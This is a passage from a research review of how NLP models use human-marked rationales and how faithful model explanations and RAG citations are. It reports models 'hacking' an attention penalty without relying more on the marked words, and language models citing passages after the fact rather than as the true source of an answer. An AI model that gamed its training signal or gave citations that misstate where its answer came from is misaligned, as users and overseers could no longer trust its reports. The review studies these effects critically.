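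The most encouraging result was for argument detection. When the test sentences covered new topics, BERT's F1 rose by 14 percent, from 0.692 to about 0.79. On familiar topics it rose by only 1 percent, from 0.808 to about 0.82. We would expect this if the marks had taught BERT to rely less on topic words. But on new topics, the average F1 of each of the other three models fell by 3 to 7 percent. They had started at about the same level as BERT, so the marks alone aren't enough to produce the gain.

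ModernBERT had the largest gain, 22 percent on one version of the hate speech data. It started at 0.499, well below BERT's 0.660, and stayed below it.

That version used every word that at least one annotator had marked. With only the words that all annotators had marked, three of the four models gained less or lost F1, and GPT-Neo gained the same. Carton, Kanoria and Tan's results on MultiRC also favoured more inclusive rationales.

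### How a shortcut can hide good evidence

Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency could predict when rationales would help. Like ERASER, they measured sufficiency as a drop in probability, but they used the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. They expected a drop near zero to mean that the rationale was informative and that training on it would therefore help more. For BERT, the correlation across the six datasets was in the expected direction (−0.49) but far from significant. The other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency also didn't predict how well a model could learn to find the marked words.

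Kamp and colleagues therefore propose calling the measure "contextual impact", because it reflects the contribution of the unmarked text as well as the content of the marked text. Suppose a model has learned that sentences mentioning the minimum wage are usually arguments. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 when it reads a full sentence in which those words are outside the marked argument, but only 0.60 when it reads the marked words alone. The drop of 0.35 comes from losing a shortcut in the context, yet it makes the rationale look insufficient, even if any reader could recognise the argument from the marked words.

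This is a serious problem for anyone who uses sufficiency to choose which rationales to train on. A rationale could score badly because the model relies on a shortcut, and that is when training on the rationale might help most.

The experiments support this account less than they seem to. Kamp and colleagues found that examples with the highest contextual impact tended to have correct predictions, and those with the lowest tended to have wrong ones. Much of this pattern follows from how contextual impact is defined. With two labels, the probability of the correct label can drop by more than 0.5 only if it starts above 0.5, so the full-text prediction was correct, and it can rise by more than 0.5 only if it starts below 0.5, so the prediction was wrong. BERT's results on new argument topics changed at exactly these thresholds.

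### More marks or more documents?

Even if rationales help, labelling more documents might help more. Metzner, Gao and colleagues compared the two in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (2025), using cancer pathology reports from three US states. The task was to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in. Specialists marked 99,125 rationales, averaging about 14 words, or 4 percent of a report.

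The researchers began with 87,252 training reports and added either 96,679 rationales as separate texts or the same number of newly labelled reports. They tested a baseline model built for long clinical texts and a version of it with an extra attention mechanism for phrases. The table shows accuracy and then F1 averaged over the cancer sites, so rare sites count as much as common ones in the F1 score.

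| Training data | Baseline model | With phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 / 0.567 | 0.900 / 0.597 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 / 0.571 | 0.904 / 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 / 0.611 | 0.908 / 0.625 |

The rationales raised the baseline model's accuracy by 0.003, too little to distinguish from chance, while the extra reports raised it by 0.018. With phrase attention, the rationales did better, raising F1 about 70 percent as much as the extra reports did. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more documents if accuracy is the goal.

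The comparison matches the number of items, not the amount of text or work. If the added reports were of typical length, they contained more than 40 times as many words as the rationales. Joshi and colleagues compared annotation time and reached the opposite conclusion for performance on new kinds of data, finding that marking rationales helped more than spending the same time labelling more texts. Metzner and colleagues tested only on reports from the same registries, where a shortcut would probably still work.

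Specialists marked these rationales while checking an automatic coding system, and only when they disagreed with its top suggestion. The rationales therefore come from reports the system got wrong, a sampling bias that Metzner and colleagues acknowledge.

Adding only a few rationales had erratic effects. The baseline model's F1 for kidney cancer rose from 0.521 to 0.522 when the researchers added 100 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites. It was 0.554 with 500 rationales per site and 0.432 with 1,000. Removing the least sufficient rationales didn't reliably help either.

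Another experiment may explain why the marks added so little. The baseline model reached 0.885 accuracy when trained on full reports, 0.881 when trained on reports without the marked text, and only 0.801 when trained on the marked text alone. The unmarked text evidently contained nearly everything the model needed to learn the task, whether from repeated evidence or from shortcuts.

Training on rationales brought the phrase-attention model's attention closer to the human marks. But adding more reports, without any marks in the training data, brought its word-level attention about as close. A closer match to human marks therefore does not reliably show even that a model has learned from them.

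### A different model, or only a different explanation?

An attention penalty directly trains a model to attend to the marked words. But a high attention weight doesn't show that the word itself affected the prediction, so the model could avoid the penalty and still base its prediction on other words.

Ferreira and colleagues tested for this by examining each trained model with explanation methods that the penalty had not targeted. One of these, DecompX, traces each word's contribution through all the layers to the output. The table shows how well two methods' scores matched the human marks on SST (50 is chance level), and the models' F1 on SST and on the longer film reviews. "Strict" training required the penalty to be close to its lowest achievable value, and rollout combines the attention weights from all layers.

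| Training | Match, last-layer attention | Match, DecompX | F1, SST | F1, longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| The same, strict | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Penalty on rollout, strict | 63.2 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

With the usual penalty, last-layer attention matched the marks far better, but the match measured by DecompX didn't change. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the penalty, because the model satisfies it without relying more on the marked words. F1 on the longer reviews rose anyway, so the greater reliance on marked words that Joshi and colleagues hoped for probably doesn't explain the gain.

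The strict penalty on rollout was harder to satisfy in this way. With it, all the explanation methods matched the marks better, which suggests a real change in reliance, but F1 fell on every test set. SST's rationales may partly explain the drop, since researchers derived them from ratings of single phrases. A model forced to concentrate on those phrases may lose useful context.

This study covers one model and one task, and DecompX is itself only an explanation method. Deletion tests give a mixed picture. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, applied a penalty to just one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that calculate attention weights. They compared the result with published scores for an ordinary BERT:

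| Measure | Ordinary BERT | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human marks | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency drop | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The overlap quadrupled while accuracy hardly changed. The sufficiency drop improved, but deleting the words with the most attention had slightly less effect than before, even though those words now matched the marks much better. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that the model learns to focus on the same evidence as people, but the deletion scores don't clearly support this. They also got similar results whichever head they chose in the upper half of the network, so it seems easy to produce a close match almost anywhere.

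*REFER* (Madani and Minervini, 2023) reports the opposite combination for a model trained on e-SNLI. With explanation regularisation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.212 to 0.310 on MultiNLI and from 0.272 to 0.320 on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap. Accuracy fell slightly, from 74.7 to 74.1 percent on MultiNLI and from 67.1 to 66.1 percent on HANS. Comprehensiveness was measured on the model's own rationales, so the increase could mean that the model relied on different words or that its rationales identified the important words better.

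Kamp and colleagues' deletion test compared BERT's and Pythia's predictions from the full text with their predictions from only the words humans had marked. If the attention penalty had taught the models to rely on those words, the difference should have shrunk. Instead, it grew on average or became more variable.

Changing the evidence is a more direct test, but it also gives mixed results. Training with marks raised the score of Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model on symmetric FEVER by less than the usual variation between runs. Joshi and colleagues found a larger gain on film reviews that people had edited to change the correct label. An attention penalty raised the share of reviews for which the model labelled the original and every edited version correctly from 73.9 to 81.3 percent. On a similar test of inference, which requires relating one sentence to another, the share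 rose only from 16.8 to 18.0 percent.

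## Do these tests work on language models that may already know the answer?

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on small models trained for a single task. A large language model can attempt the same tasks without task-specific training. It also has parametric knowledge, meaning facts it learned in training and can recall without reading them in the input.

A deletion test removes the marked sentence but not any memory the model has of the answer, so getting the same answer afterward doesn't show that the model ignored that sentence. Asking the question without the document shows whether memory or the question's wording would have been enough, but not which source the model used when it also had the document.

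*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that deletion tests are unsuitable for language models, partly for this reason. It notes that models may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing one is removed. Models can also refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural, give different answers to the same prompt, or change an answer because a comma is missing. Researchers can measure the last two effects by repeating prompts and making edits that should not matter. If deleting a comma changes 8 percent of answers and deleting the evidence changes 10 percent, the difference is too small to show much about whether the model uses the evidence.

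Their conclusion goes too far if the question is whether a model needs the evidence. If the model gives the same answer after the evidence is deleted, it did not need that evidence, whatever the reason. The reason is harder to find, and most of the newer tests are designed to find it by controlling what the model could know.

### Asking a model to mark its own evidence

Researchers can also ask a language model which words it relied on. The reply is a new kind of model rationale because the model writes it, whereas older methods calculate importance scores from the model's internals or behaviour. The reply may be wrong because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model generates its explanation in the same way as its prediction, without access to a record of how it made that prediction.

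*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared these prompted highlights with attention and two gradient-based methods. It used e-SNLI, FEVER and a small set of medical biographies in which the task is to identify the person's occupation. One version of the prompt specified how many words to list, using the number that people had marked.

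GPT-4 Turbo's highlights agreed best with the human marks, with an F1 of 52.5 on e-SNLI and 43.2 on FEVER. Three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, scored between 20.9 and 28.8 on FEVER, while randomly chosen words scored 33.9. The models sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text, which may partly explain the low scores.

Fayyaz and colleagues ran the deletion test only on the open models, masking the highlighted words and counting how often the predicted label changed. At first the test hardly worked. On e-SNLI, masking every word changed none of Mistral's or Llama 2's labels, because the models strongly favoured one label whatever they read, so no rationale could have done well. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on each task and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of labels that masking changed in the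 fine-tuned Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, in that order.

| Masked words | e-SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted highlights | 16.3 / 33.0 / 22.3 | 7.3 / 8.3 / 11.3 |
| Random words | 27.0 / 26.7 / 28.3 | 5.0 / 7.0 / 8.7 |
| Best of the three other methods | 50.0 / 46.7 / 46.0 | 12.3 / 12.3 / 14.0 |
| Human marks | 50.0 / 50.0 / 51.0 | 18.7 / 14.3 / 18.0 |
| Everything | 68.7 / 57.3 / 81.3 | 23.0 / 19.3 / 29.7 |

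On e-SNLI, two of the three models listed words that mattered less than random ones. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that methods based on attention and gradients are more faithful than prompting. This is true of the best method in each column, but not of every method. On e-SNLI, attention-based highlights changed only 31.3 percent of Llama 2's labels, slightly fewer than its prompted highlights did. The comparison also somewhat favours the attention and gradient methods, because a prompted list could be shorter than the limit but never longer.

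The FEVER results in the last row are puzzling. FEVER's two labels are about equally common, so an accurate model should change about half of its answers when all the text is removed, but these models changed at most 30 percent. The masking may have left the claim readable, which could explain the difference because RoBERTa could predict 79 percent of these labels from claims alone. If so, some of the models' apparent resistance to deletion comes from the claim's wording or from memory.

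### Letting the model answer "unknown"

A model that has to choose a label will choose one even when the evidence is missing. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoid this by adding "unknown" to the possible answers. For a film review, their test has four steps:

1. Ask the model for the review's sentiment.
2. Ask it to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
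3. Replace those words with a marker for redacted text.
4. Start a new conversation and ask for the sentiment again.

The list passes if the model can no longer determine the sentiment. The test uses a new conversation because a model that can see its earlier replies might act consistently with them. In two variations, the model itself redacts the text or edits it so the opposite label becomes correct.

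Results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For film reviews, Llama 2 did best with edits that reversed the label, Mistral with word lists, and Falcon 40B with redaction. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful for an entailment task and for simple questions about where someone is, but not for film reviews or longer stories. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

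When a text repeats its evidence, a list passes only if it covers every repetition. Memory causes a similar problem in tasks about real facts, because a model that has already learned the fact can give it instead of answering "unknown". A list that fails may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

Redaction also helps answer the objection that edited text is unfamiliar to a model. Llama 2 did about equally well whether the model or the researchers inserted the redaction markers. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the markers don't confuse the model. This is reassuring, but both versions could be equally unfamiliar to the model.

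Later studies build on these designs. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies whether training can make the same three types of explanation more faithful. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) examines sentences instead of words. It compares language models' rankings of sentences in long classroom transcripts with scores from SHAP, an established attribution method.

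### Did the model read the fact or remember it?

Multi-hop questions allow a more precise test because researchers can check whether a model already knows the answer to each step. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) did this with MuSiQue in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*. For a question like "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", they removed the document for the first step, which identifies Sam Nujoma as the first president. They separately asked the model who the first president was, without giving it any documents, so they could divide the questions by whether the model already knew the missing fact.

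The table shows the percentage of two-step questions answered correctly before and after the removal. The first three rows are for the language model Qwen2.5 7B.

| Model | Missing fact not known | Missing fact known |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 26.0 → 20.8 | 33.6 → 33.3 |
| Written reasoning first | 40.3 → 14.8 | 40.2 → 30.0 |
| Fine-tuned on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 53.8 → 39.1 | 51.1 → 46.8 |

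Without the first document, the fine-tuned Qwen lost 27.7 points when the missing fact was not in its memory and only 5.3 when it was. A model that always skipped the first step would lose little in either case, so Qwen evidently used the fact for many questions and could take it from either the document or memory.

The fine-tuned model still answered 36.2 percent of the questions without either source of the first fact. It may have found the only plausible answer in the remaining documents, or remembered the final answer. When the same model was not fine-tuned and wrote out its reasoning first, it kept a much smaller share of its correct answers. This suggests that writing out its reasoning made it depend more on the missing fact.

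The two columns contain different questions, so the comparison isn't perfect. The facts a model knows tend to be about well-known people and places, and it may also know more about the later steps in those questions. A single question can also miss knowledge that a different wording would reveal.

Models can answer more than one step from memory. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended MuSiQue questions to four steps, at least one of which involves mathematics, and tested models on both the full questions and the separate steps. Each question had four answer options. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 49.2 percent of the full questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 55.4 percent. With written reasoning, they reached 70.8 and 73.1 percent.

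Models often failed to connect facts they knew. Across the models, when all four separate steps were correct, the full answer was correct only about 60 percent of the time without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning added 21.9 points in these cases, but nothing when three of the four steps were wrong. A newly written question therefore doesn't rule out memory, because a model may be able to assemble the answer from facts it already knows.

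Even here, a model can skip steps. One question asks about a political party in the home country of whoever wrote *Candida*. All four options are Irish parties, so a model doesn't need to know that Bernard Shaw wrote the play or that he came from Ireland.

A model might also skip the intermediate steps because it has often seen the start of the chain and the final answer together. For instance, it could associate Namibia with the second president's name without working out who came first. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, describes a 2025 study of such shortcuts by Yang and colleagues. When the shortcuts were unavailable, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Yang and colleagues also found a representation of the intermediate name in a model's internal states when it reasoned through that name, but not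 when it took the shortcut. The drop may partly reflect harder questions, since names that rarely occur together are probably also less familiar.

### Invented events

The most direct way to rule out memory is to invent the facts. NeoQA is a dataset of questions about fictional news events. One question asks what process confirmed that an app met data protection standards, according to the person who expressed regret about delays in Norhaven. One article identifies this person as Dr. Elara Tovrin, and another quotes Tovrin on the app's privacy and mentions an independent security audit. Neither the app nor Norhaven exists, so no model can have learned about them before the dataset came out.

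A model could still use the other shortcuts when the facts are invented. It could match "data protection standards" to the article about the audit without identifying who expressed regret. The questions are also multiple-choice, so a model might pick the right option only because it shares words with the text.

In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) used NeoQA and MuSiQue to study why language models miss evidence. Each question came with 18 documents, two of which contained the evidence. The researchers varied the positions of these two and added two controls, one with only the evidence and one with no documents.

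Without documents, the models answered at most 1.8 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the documents instead of memory. But most models responded that the question was unanswerable, so this control may show only that they decline to answer when given no documents. Qwen2.5 7B scored zero on two-step questions in this control, yet Huang and colleagues found that the same model had learned the first fact needed for some MuSiQue questions. A model that doesn't answer from memory alone may still use memory to fill a gap between documents.

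On MuSiQue, Ministral 8B answered 29.7 percent of the questions when both evidence documents were among the first six documents, but only 18.7 percent when both were among the middle six. With one in each group, it answered 21.5 percent, which is below the midpoint of those two scores, 24.2 percent. We would expect this if the model often needed both documents and overlooked the one in the middle. It could also happen if the model needed only one document and that one was usually in the middle.

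Zhang and colleagues then told the models which two documents contained the answer. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the evidence was among the last six documents. Many of the errors therefore came from overlooking evidence, although the hint also made the task easier by reducing the search from 18 documents to two.

Their abstract reports that "thinking" models, which generate a long stretch of reasoning before answering, do as well with distracting documents as with the evidence alone. They tested only one such model, Qwen3 8B in its thinking mode, and the claim fits its results on NeoQA better than those on MuSiQue. Their appendix reports that distractors lowered this model's accuracy on MuSiQue too. Pointing out the evidence raised its score there by 2.6 to 5.3 points, so it had been missing some of the evidence.

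### Correct citations and faithful citations

Many language models now answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and the model writes an answer that cites them. A citation is another kind of model rationale, and people often treat it as a record of where the answer came from.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the model to make it. For example, if a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so, the citation is correct. But the model could have recalled the answer first and then looked for a passage that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer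 would read the same if the model had relied on the passage, so checking whether the passage supports the answer can't show which of the two happened.

The researchers looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations. They gave the model real search questions with five passages each. They then took a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for the same phrase. A careful reader would not cite it, because a phrase without context does not support the answer.

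| Passage that received the phrase | Cited for it |
|---|---|
| Random | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

These figures cover only the cases where the model repeated the original phrase, which it did 63 to 70 percent of the time. The experiment measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation. Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57 percent of citations being post-rationalised, which the experiment doesn't measure. The model may have taken its answer from the original passage and then chosen its citations by matching words, which would make the citation careless but wouldn't show that the answer came from memory. A relevant passage about penguins might also partly support the statement even without the added phrase.

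The original experiment did not compare the passages containing the phrase with the same passages without it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the experiment with this control. It also compares Qwen2.5 7B with three models trained from it to search for information. Their training rewarded correct final answers but did not directly reward citing the passages they used.

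*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly where an answer came from by altering the documents. For the question about Germany, this would mean replacing "Berlin" with, say, "Hamburg" throughout the passages and their titles, then generating the answer again. The model used the passages if it answers "Hamburg" and memory if it still answers "Berlin". The test discards answers that contain both names or neither. It also excludes cases where the value being replaced appears in the question, because the question has to stay the same.

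This is a better test than deletion because the passage and the model's memory now give different answers. But the conflict may itself change which source the model uses. A model that would have relied on a true passage may reject the altered one because it recognises that Hamburg is not the capital. Another may follow the altered passage although it answered the original question from memory. The test shows which source a model follows when the two disagree, and that is only a guide to which one it used when they agreed. Less familiar facts would reduce the problem, because a model has less reason to reject a false date for an obscure album than a false capital.

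Neither experiment examines how a model chooses a citation internally. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) does, starting from the same definition of a faithful citation.

### Deletion tests on generated answers

A classifier gives each label a probability, so a deletion test can compare a label's probability before and after text is deleted. A language model may instead write several sentences, and two answers with different wording can mean the same thing. One solution is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how likely the model would be to write it after part of the prompt is deleted.

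The model's own words can then hide its reliance on the prompt. Suppose it answers the earlier question about the Cold War by writing "The Cold War started in 1947" and then "The country is India". If we delete the Cold War paragraph but keep the first sentence of the answer, the model can still get the year from that sentence. The probability of "India" may barely change, even though the model originally got the year from the paragraph.

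Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, count influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. They first use an ordinary attribution method to score how strongly each generated word or sentence depends on everything before it. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. A prompt sentence's total influence on the final answer is its direct influence plus its indirect influence through the text the model has already generated.

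Suppose "India" depends 0.1 on the Cold War paragraph, 0.4 on the India paragraph and 0.5 on the model's sentence about 1947. That sentence in turn depends 0.9 on the Cold War paragraph and 0.1 on the India paragraph.

| Source | Direct | Through the model's sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War paragraph | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| India paragraph | 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.45 |

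The Cold War paragraph looks almost irrelevant to methods that count only direct influence. Walker and Ewetz tested their method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40 percent over such methods.

However, their calculation assigns no share to the model's memory. The shares always add up to 1 across the prompt, so even if the model recalled the answer from training, the calculation would divide all the influence among the prompt sentences. The scores can show which parts of the prompt mattered relative to one another, but a separate test is needed to show whether the prompt mattered at all.

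Many commercial models don't reveal probabilities or internal states. For these, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a substitute model on the language model's prompts and responses. The substitute learns to give a low score, called energy, to prompt and response sentences that belong together, and a high score to mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the response by minimising

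cost = energy(selected sentences, output) − energy(other sentences, output) + λ × amount selected

The first term resembles sufficiency because the selected sentences should fit the output well, and the second resembles comprehensiveness because the remaining sentences should fit it badly. After training, the network can explain a response without querying the language model again.

The method's developers describe it as observational rather than causal. The substitute learns which sentences go together, so it would probably select a passage that names Berlin as the capital whether the language model had read the answer there or remembered it. A correct but unfaithful citation has the same problem. During training, the substitute can also learn from the language model's new responses to the selected sentences, which ties the scores more closely to the language model's behaviour, but the developers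 found this step unnecessary on standard benchmarks.

### Which older findings carry over

Findings about the datasets still hold because they don't depend on which model is tested. FEVER's annotators missed some of the evidence, and many of its labels can be predicted from the claims alone. We can't infer from BERT's results whether a particular language model uses this shortcut.

Here too, highlights that match human marks more closely don't necessarily better reflect what the model relies on. On the medical biographies, the fine-tuned Llama 3's prompted highlights matched the human marks much better than gradient times input did, with an F1 of 59.8 against 46.7. But masking the prompted words changed 16.1 percent of the model's labels, while masking the words chosen by gradient times input changed 18.8 percent. That difference is about three biographies, so there was no sign that the prompted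 highlights were more faithful.

The benefit of isolating the evidence seems to depend on the model's ability and the amount of distracting text. BERT did better on MultiRC when it read only the marked evidence, while GPT-4 did worse. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than GPT-4 but much smaller, answered 40.5 percent of Zhang and colleagues' MuSiQue questions from the two evidence documents alone and an average of 23.3 percent when 16 other documents surrounded them.

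Larger models can also learn the shortcuts that researchers found in small trained models when they are trained on the same kind of data. Qwen2.5 7B's overall accuracy was 28.6 percent when it gave only an answer, and fine-tuning it on MuSiQue's answerable questions raised this to 58.1 percent. But on four-step questions whose first fact the model had not learned, removing the document with that fact barely changed the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which went from 56.2 to 57.2 percent.
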